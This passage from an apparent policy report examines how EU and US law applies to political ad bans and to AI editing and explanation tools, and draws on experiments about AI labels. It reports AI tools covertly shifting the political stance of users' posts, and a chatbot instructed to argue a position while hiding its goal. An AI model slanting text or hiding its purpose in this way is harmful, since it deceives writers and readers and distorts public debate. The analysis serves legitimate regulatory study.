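The Christian Democrats (CDU) in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania spent more on the quality of their posts, their own digital infrastructure and offline campaigning. The Left Party in Saxony-Anhalt had a much larger budget for events. Martin Fuchs, who has analysed digital campaigns for more than a decade, noticed more advertising in cinemas and regional newspapers. He also counted 40,000 more posters in Saxony-Anhalt than at the previous election, and new parties accounted for only part of the increase.

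Supporters of every party see the same posters, which is an advantage over targeted advertisements. But many campaigners missed being able to reach people in a particular area. Some had also used advertisements to reach voters outside their usual following, whom they found hard to reach with ordinary posts.

These interviews are good evidence of how campaigns adapted, but not of how well the new methods worked. Dachwitz spoke to people from a handful of party organisations before the elections and did not approach the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Campaign staff also have little reason to tell a journalist that their new strategy is failing.

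Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, argues that the bans helped the AfD. In the three months before the 2025 federal election, parties and other political actors in Germany had spent about €14 million on online advertisements. The AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the CDU and the Social Democrats each spent about five times as much as the AfD.

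The bans therefore deprived the AfD's rivals of a tool that the AfD had hardly used. Parties were left to compete for attention in the platforms' feeds, where emotional and divisive posts tend to do well. Who Targets Me concludes that the loss of advertising "probably helped shape the result" of the election in Saxony-Anhalt but didn't decide it.

The spending figures show which parties lost most access to voters, but not how many votes they lost. The advertisements may have had little effect, and the parties could spend the money on something else. To estimate the effect on votes, researchers would have to compare the results with those in similar places where advertising had continued, which is difficult because the bans began across the EU at once.

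### Whether the law or the platforms are to blame

Who Targets Me thinks the regulation tried to do too much, and that a law limited to transparency and checks on advertisers would probably have kept Meta and Google in the market. The EU's general data protection law already restricted the use of personal data, so the additional rules on targeting brought a small benefit and large drawbacks. The group argues that online campaigns are now harder to scrutinise in Europe than in many other places, because they have moved from labelled advertisements to influencers and ordinary posts.

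In the commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* ("With their ban, Meta and Google are helping the AfD"), Dachwitz (2026) blames the companies, arguing that they chose to ban political advertising rather than follow the new rules. He sees this as a calculated move to pressure politicians and cites a former Facebook employee's account of a 2014 strategy. According to her, the executive Joel Kaplan wanted politicians to depend on Facebook advertising so that they would be reluctant to regulate the company.

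An account of a strategy from 2014 is weak evidence of Meta's motives in 2025. Compliance costs could explain the decision without any plan to influence lawmakers, especially if political advertising brought in little money compared with the fines Meta risked. But Dachwitz is right that the companies had a choice. He concludes that politicians should worry less about when they can advertise again and more about feeds that reward outrage.

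Both sides hold that the feeds favour the AfD, and neither wants a return to unrestricted targeting. They disagree about whether lawmakers should have given up some protection of personal data to keep the platforms' cooperation. The experiments give some support to a narrower law, because tailoring seems to make messages only slightly more persuasive on average. They don't settle the matter, since people can reasonably object to the use of their political opinions or health data even if it hardly changes anyone's mind.

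The European Commission adopted technical rules for the EU's repository of political advertisements on 9 April 2026, one day before its legal deadline, and is using them to set the repository up. By then, Meta and Google had refused political advertisements in the EU for about six months, so much of the advertising that the repository is meant to record had officially stopped.

On 4 November, Commissioner Michael McGrath hosted interested groups in Brussels for an *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*. Meta had complained that the regulation was unclear and hard to comply with, and the meeting's aims included addressing both problems. Clearer guidance could make it less risky for platforms to carry political advertisements again, but only new legislation could remove the consent rule or the ban on profiling with sensitive data. Who Targets Me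 doubts that Meta and Google would return even if the EU changed the law.

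## Why existing law hardly reaches AI writing and explanation tools

Laws on political advertising depend on features that authorities can look for, such as a sponsor whose name must appear on the advertisement. The table shows which of these features are present when an AI tool edits a user's post and when a tool like X's "Explain this post" explains someone else's.

| What advertising law relies on | Political advertisement | AI edits a post | AI explains a post |
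|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The party, company or person behind the message | None, because users publish in their own name | None, because the platform supplies the text itself |
| Payment | Usually a payment to publish the message | None for the message, though the tool may require a subscription | None for the message |
| Separate message | Yes | No, the change becomes part of the user's post | Yes, but each reader may get a different text |
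| Chosen audience | Often | No, the post goes to the author's usual readers | No, anyone can press the button |
| Personal data | Often used to choose the audience | Not needed | Not needed |
| Intention to influence politics | Yes | Not needed for a bias to arise | Not needed for a bias to arise |

An explanation is more like an advertisement than an edit is, because it is a separate text that an authority could collect and compare with others. But it has no sponsor, and it can favor one side even if nobody at X wants a political result.

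Even if a platform slanted its tool on purpose, the European Union's political advertising regulation would cover very little of what it did. The regulation's rules on labels and sponsors apply only to advertising services, which someone normally pays for. According to the recitals, only the limits on using personal data for targeting apply to in-house messages, and a slanted explanation doesn't need such data. If a party paid X to slant its explanations, there would be a sponsor and a payment, so the rest of the regulation could apply too.

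### Why one edited post proves little

Suppose the user who wrote that AI "might be a useful tool" in schools complains to a regulator that the editing tool removed the word "might". The platform could reply, perhaps truthfully, that the tool makes every post livelier and that the user approved the new version.

To find out whether the tool favours AI in schools, the regulator would have to see how it rewrites posts that oppose it. If the tool turns "AI might be a poor substitute for a teacher" into "Nothing can replace a great teacher!", it has favoured neither side. If it produces "AI can't replace great teachers, but it can support them", it has moved both posts in the same direction.

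Even two such edits could be a coincidence, because a model's answers vary. A tool might, for example, move posts towards "in favour" by an average of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 40% of the edits would move posts the other way. With 25 edits, the margin of error would be about 0.08, so a regulator couldn't rule out an average of zero. It would fall to about 0.012 with 1,000 edits, which is small enough to show the bias clearly.

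Only the platform is likely to have 1,000 pairs of drafts and edited posts. Individual users have little reason to complain, since each has lost at most a word or two and may prefer the new version. A law that makes companies examine their whole service is therefore more likely to detect this kind of bias than one that relies on complaints about particular texts, which would miss it almost entirely.

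### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have begun to apply in stages since then. Tsirtsis and colleagues incorrectly describe it as "not yet in force".

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed some of the dates in July 2026. The table shows the resulting timetable for the parts that might cover AI writing and explanation tools.

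| Part of the AI Act | Subject | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Ban on manipulative techniques | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 53 and 55 | Duties for general-purpose AI models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50 | Disclosure of AI use and marking of AI output | Since 2 August 2026, with marking by older systems due by 2 December 2026 |
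| Annex III | High-risk systems, including some election tools | From 2 December 2027 |

Companies that released a general-purpose model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the AI Act. Apart from that, only the Act's rules on high-risk systems have yet to take effect. The Act is therefore weak in this area more because of what its provisions cover than because of when they apply.

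### The ban on manipulative techniques

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour or has that effect. Significant harm must also be reasonably likely, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains.

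An editing tool is unlikely to count as subliminal. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission's guidance gives the example of images or text that flash past too quickly for viewers to notice. A user of an editing tool can read every word of the new version, even if few people check it carefully.

It is harder to say whether the tool is manipulative or deceptive. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend to manipulate people, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the ban can apply without intent. So a platform couldn't escape the ban just by showing that the bias was accidental. It could argue that its tool only persuades people, since the guidance allows "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as transparent and respectful of individual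 autonomy. This defence might fail if the platform promises that the tool will keep a user's meaning and the tool then changes it, because that is not very transparent.

The Act is also hard to apply because it requires that the technique lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and most of the experiments measured opinions, not decisions. In the British trust game, which did measure a decision, AI assistance changed the amount that readers gave away by less than two pence.

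The largest obstacle is the requirement to show significant harm. *Recital 29* of the EU AI Act describes this as "in particular" a sufficiently important effect on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Slightly strengthening someone's opinion about nuclear energy is none of these. The words "in particular" leave the list open, so a court could decide that damage to an election also counts, but it would presumably want evidence that the tool had caused such damage, which no study has provided.

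The ban would be easier to apply to a company that secretly instructed its assistant to argue for one side, as researchers did in the autocomplete experiments. The results of those experiments would be strong evidence that the technique is manipulative, but the authorities would still have to prove that it was likely to cause significant harm.

### Disclosure and marking

Article 50 makes companies disclose their use of AI but "does not restrict what AI can be used for", according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. A tool can fully comply with Article 50 and still slant posts in one direction.

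The article gives different duties to providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and deployers, which use AI systems for professional purposes. In *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains how to apply these duties, but its advice is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

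Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule covers AI bots on social networks, which would include Grok's public replies. It doesn't cover autocomplete, although the best evidence that writing tools change users' opinions comes from experiments with autocomplete. It also doesn't cover people who read an AI-edited post, because they receive the text from another person and don't interact with the AI.

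Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. The Omnibus gave systems on the market before 2 August 2026 four extra months to comply, until 2 December 2026. "Explain this post" dates from 2024, so it qualified for the extension. LinkedIn's Post Proofreader reached members in September, so it had to comply from the start if it counts as a new system and the marking duty covers it.

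The duty may well not cover it, because the Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing and tools that don't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. A spelling checker clearly qualifies. A tool that turned a sarcastic post about climate change into a sincere one would substantially alter its meaning. Most of the edits that concern researchers fall between these cases. Removing "might" from one post is arguably a small change, even if removing it from a million posts is not. The exemption focuses on the individual text, where a small bias is hardest to see.

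A machine-readable mark shows only that AI produced or changed a text. It doesn't record the author's original wording, so it can't show which way the edit shifted the opinion expressed in the post.

Some deployers must tell readers directly about AI text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, so a nurse who uses it to polish a post about abortion on her own account doesn't have to disclose that. A platform that only hosts her post isn't a deployer, so the duty doesn't apply to it either. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve any AI marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

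LinkedIn complicates this exemption because many members post there for work. A freelance consultant who explains a proposed pensions law to attract clients is acting professionally, and she may also be informing the public. She could avoid labelling an AI-written post if she had reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. But according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, the review must be substantive and include fact-checking. The exception no longer applies if AI makes any substantive change after the author has signed off on the text.

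This standard fits editing buttons badly, since people tend to press them just before publishing. Writers in the British experiments seldom changed the AI's paragraph. Some may have read it carefully and agreed with it, but someone who glances at a new version and clicks "post" probably hasn't done a substantive review. Many professional users may therefore owe their readers a label without realising it, and an authority would probably struggle to find them.

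X is more than a host for "Explain this post", because it runs the tool itself. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that a platform could, in specific cases, be a deployer that informs the public. X could argue that showing an explanation to the one reader who asked for it doesn't count as publishing it. If X lost that argument, it would have to disclose that AI had written the text, which readers who press a Grok button already know.

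### Duties of companies that build models

Most writing tools run on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested them, including evaluation results. Providers must also inform companies that build products with a model about its capabilities and limitations. Tsirtsis and colleagues consider it unclear whether these duties include testing for shifts in stance or telling anyone about them.

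The documentation would be of limited use even if it included such tests. Providers have to show it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. It also describes the model, whereas the lean in the rebuilt version of "Explain this post" depended mainly on one sentence in X's template. A model could pass a test for political balance and still become slanted when a platform added its own instructions.

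Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, look for and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

Many models that could run an editing tool are below this threshold, including Gemma-3-12B, which shifted stance on every Twitter topic. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Gemma-3-12B has about 12 billion parameters, and Google trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

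For larger models, the definition of systemic risk matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues associate systemic risk with illegal, false or discriminatory content and disinformation, so they think biased edits are unlikely to qualify. Their examples come mainly from a recital, and the definition in the Act is broader. It includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on "society as a whole". An edited post can contribute to such an effect without containing a false statement.

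But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small models that anyone can download show the same bias, so a provider could argue that the bias is unrelated to its model's advanced capabilities. The researchers don't make this point, but it strengthens their conclusion.

By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers harmful manipulation. The code sets out how providers can meet their duties, and its safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation among four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess. It describes this risk as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

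Several parts of this description fit AI writing tools. It covers beliefs as well as behaviour, so it is broader than the ban in Article 5. It also refers to large populations and emphasises influence that people can't reasonably detect. However, a distortion is "strategic" only if somebody is pursuing an aim. When a model makes posts more favourable to feminism because of its training data, it isn't obvious that anybody is pursuing one.

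The code is therefore more relevant to deliberate misuse. A provider that took it seriously could test how easily a customer can make the model slant its edits, and the experiments with Gemma suggest that one added sentence may be enough. The code gives a provider less reason to measure the bias the model shows without such a sentence.

Providers don't have to sign the code. In 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers manipulation. The recitals of the European Union's Omnibus also describe such codes as having limited legal effect, because following one doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the law.

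### Election tools as high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote or the result of an election or referendum. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. If these duties applied to an editing tool, they would be the most useful in the Act, because the provider would have to look for bias before anyone complained.

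The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for systems intended to influence voting almost certainly don't apply to these tools. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and LinkedIn and X describe their tools as ways to improve or understand posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues agree that the tools are outside this category, but suggest that the Act could apply if research showed that they influence opinion or voting. That reading of Annex III seems too hopeful, because proof of an effect doesn't change what the provider intended. Such proof would be more useful under Article 5, which covers effects as well as aims.

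The Omnibus did remove one possible obstacle to voluntary checks. Data on political opinions are sensitive under EU law, so comparing how a tool treats users on the left and the right can be legally risky. A new Article 4a lets companies use such data to detect and correct certain biases, including those likely to harm fundamental rights, if no other data would do. It explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. A company may also struggle to show that it needs its users' data, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found the bias using public collections of labelled posts.

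### What the Digital Services Act asks of platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has extra rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and LinkedIn. These rules concern the service as a whole, so they avoid the problem of proving bias from a single post.

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The article lists illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, harm to public health and minors, and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing a feature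 or testing an algorithm.

Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether judges would treat biased edits as a systemic risk. They believe that such edits could harm civic discourse and freedom of expression, but say that researchers have yet to establish a causal link. They also argue that biased text doesn't seem to reach the level of a human rights violation, or of misinformation and disinformation, which must be false or misleading. Elsewhere in the study, however, they call existing rules "powerless" against the risks of biased AI text. The title of the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* reflects that firmer view.

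The wording of Article 34 supports these doubts less than the researchers suggest. It lists effects on civic discourse separately from illegal content, and those effects need not involve a falsehood. If an AI tool made millions of people sound more certain than they are, their posts could distort citizens' picture of public opinion without containing any false claims.

The article also covers foreseeable effects that haven't happened, so a platform can't wait for proof that its tool changed public opinion before it assesses the risk. The experiments on writers and readers and the measurements of edited posts arguably make some effect foreseeable. The mathematical model is weaker evidence, because the researchers have not yet tested its predictions with users of a real platform.

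The Omnibus strengthens this reading. Its recitals describe the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits under the Digital Services Act as the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system built into a very large platform. Lawmakers wrote this after AI tools had become common on social networks, so they evidently expected platforms to include the tools in their assessments. The recitals don't settle whether a political lean is one of the risks platforms must look for.

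The word "negative" is a greater difficulty, because a change in average opinion isn't obviously bad for civic discourse. People who support gun control might welcome posts that favour it. An authority would need a reason to call the change negative that doesn't depend on which side gains. It could argue that the tool misrepresents users without their knowledge, or that one company's instructions affect a public debate in a way nobody can see. Both arguments are reasonable, but no court has accepted either for AI editing.

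A platform also has considerable freedom in how it carries out the assessment. It could consider the tool, conclude that the risk is small because few members use it, and do nothing more. LinkedIn, for example, could have cited its chief executive's remark about low use of its enhancer. To challenge such a conclusion, the Commission would have to show that the assessment was careless or the measures inadequate, which is much harder than showing that an advertisement has no label.

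Article 34 probably requires large platforms to consider whether their AI tools distort political debate, though it doesn't clearly require the tools to be neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues are therefore right that the bias itself is legal, but they may underestimate platforms' duty to look for it.

### Audits and access to data

Under Article 37, independent auditors must check every year, at the platform's expense, whether it is meeting its duties. Auditors could ask whether the platform assessed its AI tools properly, but they don't have to repeat the experiments on stance. If the platform never considered directional bias, an auditor would have to notice the omission without any figures pointing to it.

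Article 40 could be more useful because it lets approved researchers request data that platforms don't publish, to study systemic risks or measures against them. For an editing tool, the most valuable data would be users' drafts, the versions the tool returned and the posts users published. With these, researchers could measure the bias in real use and how often users corrected it.

Such a request would raise serious privacy concerns, because drafts may contain things people decided not to publish. The platform might also have deleted the drafts. For "Explain this post", researchers could ask for a sample of real explanations instead of rebuilding the feature through xAI's programming interface.

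Tsirtsis and colleagues are also sceptical about enforcement. They cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a commitment to help fund an independent body for researchers' access to data. That commitment was part of a voluntary code on disinformation, so Article 40 still applies. But the withdrawals suggest that researchers shouldn't expect much cooperation beyond what the law requires.

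### Proceedings against X and over Grok

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about whether accounts were verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. X appealed. The finding on data access matters most here, because independent researchers can't measure bias on X without data or some other way to test its tools.

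The Commission opened another investigation in January 2026, this time into Grok, after an outcry over sexualised images that users had made of real people. It would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including the spread of illegal content and harm related to gender-based violence. The Commission also extended an existing investigation into X's recommendation system, which X had said it would base on Grok.

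In its Grok investigation, the Commission set out to determine whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before introducing Grok functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks. A finding against X would support the view that a platform must assess an important AI feature before release, which could matter for explanation tools. It wouldn't establish that a political lean is a systemic risk, because the investigation into Grok's functions focused on images that were often illegal and caused obvious harm to the people in them.

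Paris prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in July 2025 into alleged manipulation of X's algorithm, and later widened it to include output from Grok. X denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated. Criminal law may work against deliberate interference, but it is poorly suited to addressing unintended bias.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act on AI systems built into large platforms. The Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and preserve relevant data. These powers should allow it to see instructions that a platform doesn't publish and check whether published instructions match those in use.

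The Commission therefore enforces both laws against X, but according to the recitals of the European Union's Omnibus, it can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the AI Office obtained an unpublished template, the officials responsible for the Digital Services Act might have to request it again under their own powers. This restriction protects companies from unlimited searches, but it complicates enforcement when each law covers only part of the problem.

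### The United States

American law gives platforms much more freedom to choose what their users see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate content. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state can't interfere just to create what it considers a better balance of views. The court sent the cases back to lower courts without deciding whether every part of the laws was unconstitutional.

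Under this reasoning, a state would have difficulty requiring X to provide politically balanced explanations. A company that tells its model to challenge mainstream narratives has made an editorial choice, like a magazine that hires a contrarian columnist. An accidental bias is less clearly expression, because nobody at the company chose to convey it. In a separate opinion in the same case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the protection would be as strong if a company left such decisions to AI. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

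A post edited with an AI tool is still the user's own speech, which has strong legal protection, even though the company's model wrote some of the words. A law against biased editing would have to regulate the tool without limiting what users can say with it.

Some American officials have nevertheless demanded political neutrality from AI companies. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. He suggested the answers might violate the state's consumer protection law. The case shows how easily a demand for neutrality can become a complaint about one unwelcome answer, which, like a single edited post, is weak evidence of bias.

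President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" in the same month. It instructs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't regulate the tools that LinkedIn or X offer the public.

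The order also lets suppliers meet part of this requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt. X already publishes the template for "Explain this post", but people could not have known from reading it that one of its general guidelines would favour the pro-life side on abortion.

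## What transparency and consent could mean

In July 2026, Wachter and colleagues announced their findings under a headline saying that AI-powered social media can "subtly manipulate opinion at scale". People who accuse companies of manipulation usually want them to disclose what they are doing or ask permission first. But philosophers disagree about whether an unintended bias counts as manipulation.

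### Whether an unintended bias is manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a vulnerability, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it.

The user whose post lost the word "might" could discover the edit by comparing the two versions. The direction of the bias is much harder to spot because a single post doesn't reveal it. A weakness in writers may also help the bias go unchallenged, since those who like clear, confident prose tend to accept a more extreme text along with it. But nobody set out to exploit that weakness or to make posts favour AI in schools. Ordinary editing bias therefore doesn't meet the full definition, although secretly instructing a tool to favour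 one side probably would.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In his example, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. This is manipulative even though she can see exactly what he is doing. If manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the target noticed it. Klenk worries that this definition would make victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation and encourage governments to educate the public instead of regulating companies. A platform could then respond to any complaint about its editing tool by telling users to read the edits more carefully.

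According to Klenk, people manipulate when they want to produce some effect in others and don't care whether their method shows those others any reasons for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) extends this to software by looking at the software's function instead of anyone's intention. A video recommender, for example, has the function of keeping people watching, and it doesn't choose the next video based on whether the viewer has a good reason to watch it.

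An "Improve my post" button could fit this account if a company had tuned it to produce posts that attract attention. The tool would delete "might" because livelier posts do well, not because anyone had found a reason to be more certain. However, the account concerns the effect the tool exists to produce, which would be attention. A shift in favour of AI in schools would only be a by-product. The tool might therefore manipulate readers into paying attention without manipulating them about schools. Klenk warns that his account could class too much generative AI as manipulative.

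X's "Explain this post" is a harder case because it does give readers reasons, in the form of facts. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that accurate information can still be manipulative if someone selects it in a misleading way. X asks Grok for context that is surprising or entertaining as well as relevant, so Grok doesn't choose facts only to help readers judge the post.

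Those who think manipulation needs intent can deny that software manipulates anyone. The alternatives the encyclopedia lists include that manipulation may not need intent, that software may manipulate only in a looser sense, and that a system may be manipulative when its designers took too little care to prevent it. This last view suits editing tools best, because it makes a company's responsibility depend on what it knew or should have checked. Companies had some excuse for not looking for editing bias before anyone had measured it, but that excuse is much weaker now that researchers have published their results and method.

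Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy, their capacity to make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test for a loss of autonomy instead of assuming it. The encyclopedia also warns against using the charge of manipulation to dismiss people whose choices we dislike. For example, someone who comes to support gun control after reading AI-edited posts may have found good arguments in them.

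The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for practical purposes, we identify what bothers people about an influence and ask whether it is objectionable. Editing tools raise two problems, whatever philosophers call them. Writers can't see which way the tool slants their text, and readers mistake the tool's emphasis for the writer's.

### Whose consent matters

A writer who presses the button and publishes the result has agreed to the rewrite and its wording, but not to using a tool that moves everyone's posts towards one side, because nothing on the screen mentions that effect. A notice such as "In tests, this tool made posts about gun control more favourable to it" would let the writer make an informed choice.

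Readers of a post did not choose to have AI help write it, but requiring their permission would be odd, since people have always asked friends to improve their letters without consulting the recipient. Readers can more reasonably object to being misled about what the writer thinks. With "Explain this post", the roles are reversed, because the reader asks for the explanation and the post's author has no say in how Grok presents the post.

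In the mathematical model, opinion shifts even among people who never use the tool, because they read posts by people who do. One person's refusal to use it would hardly change that, and no user can consent for everyone else. The nearest equivalent to individual consent is a collective decision, made through legislation or public consultation. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) describes projects in which members of the public deliberated about cyberbullying on social platforms and about the rules that guide AI models. A similar panel could discuss how large a shift in stance a platform should tolerate before it has to change its tool.

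Consent to the use of personal data doesn't protect people who use an AI editing tool or people who read the resulting posts. It works for targeted advertising because the advertiser needs data about the person who will see the message, and that person can refuse. An editing tool needs only the draft, so it would still delete "might" from a sentence even if the user refused every use of their profile. The post's readers have no data to withhold, and average opinion can shift without anyone building a profile. A platform could obtain valid consent from every user and still run a tool that favours one side.

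### What AI labels do to readers

A platform could at least tell readers that AI helped write a post. In experiments, such labels have often changed what people think of a text or its author but done little to make the text less persuasive.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They showed each of 1,601 Americans one message, attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, yet their support changed by almost the same amount as that of people who saw no label, with a difference of 0.11 points (95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also had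 no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels on a chatbot that argued for a policy. They randomly divided 1,500 British adults into three groups:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
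| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, realised they were talking to an AI. Readers on a social network often don't know when AI is involved, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result doesn't settle whether labels are useful in feeds.

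The longer disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. It roughly halved the effect, whereas the warnings about biased autocomplete failed. But it worked by exposing the chatbot's purpose, and an editing tool with an unintended bias has no such purpose to expose. It might only be instructed to keep the user's voice and meaning. This kind of disclosure is therefore better suited to tools that a company has slanted deliberately. Such a company would be reluctant to provide it, because participants who saw the instructions also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

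Warning people about an AI's flaw doesn't always protect them from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 experiment with 2,610 people, some participants learned that the AI was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They trusted it slightly less (d = −0.18 for moral trust), but the warnings had only a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. A label that only identified it as an AI didn't measurably change participants' view of it.

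Labels have had clearer effects on whether people believe news. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that a label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. A later experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), found a similar drop in a representative British sample, with limited effects beyond that. Labels may affect headlines more than they affected the policy messages because a headline gives readers little argument to judge for themselves, so they rely more on its source.

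Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers assuming that AI had done all the work. That would be unfair to someone who wrote a careful post and used AI to tidy two sentences, since readers might treat the post as entirely machine-written.

Labels can also affect how people see unlabelled posts. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. The same could happen with text if a platform labelled posts written with its own tool but couldn't recognise those pasted in from an outside chatbot.

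Writers have a good reason to avoid labels. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, which social networks now offer.

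The wording of a disclosure may affect readers' trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared disclosures on news articles and found that a detailed one reduced trust while a single line did not. Both led readers to check sources more often, which is arguably what a label should do. Because the study had only 40 participants, it supports testing short labels more than relying on them.

### Why a label doesn't reveal the direction

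*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that describe how content was made from labels that concern its potential for harm. "AI was used" describes only how a post was made. Suppose one tool moves a post about nuclear energy from 0.40 to 0.45 on the stance scale and another moves it to 0.35. Both versions would carry the same label, so readers couldn't tell from it whether to subtract 0.05 or add it to recover the writer's opinion.

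Readers might instead give labelled posts less weight. For example, half the posts on a network might have labels. If users and non-users of the tool both start with an average opinion of 0.45, and the tool raises the average in labelled posts to 0.55, a reader who counts all posts equally would estimate the overall average at 0.50. One who gives labelled posts half the weight of the others would estimate about 0.483. This removes a third of the error, but it also gives less weight to everyone who used the tool, including people whose posts the tool hardly changed.

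A label that gave the direction would be more useful, but somebody would first have to measure it.

### What each remedy could achieve

The table compares six remedies that platforms or lawmakers could adopt.

| Remedy | What it could detect or prevent | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show writers every change | Unwanted changes to their own post | A lean across many posts | Writers' time and attention |
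| Limit tools to proofreading | Most changes of emphasis | Changes a model makes against instructions | Less help for people who find writing hard |
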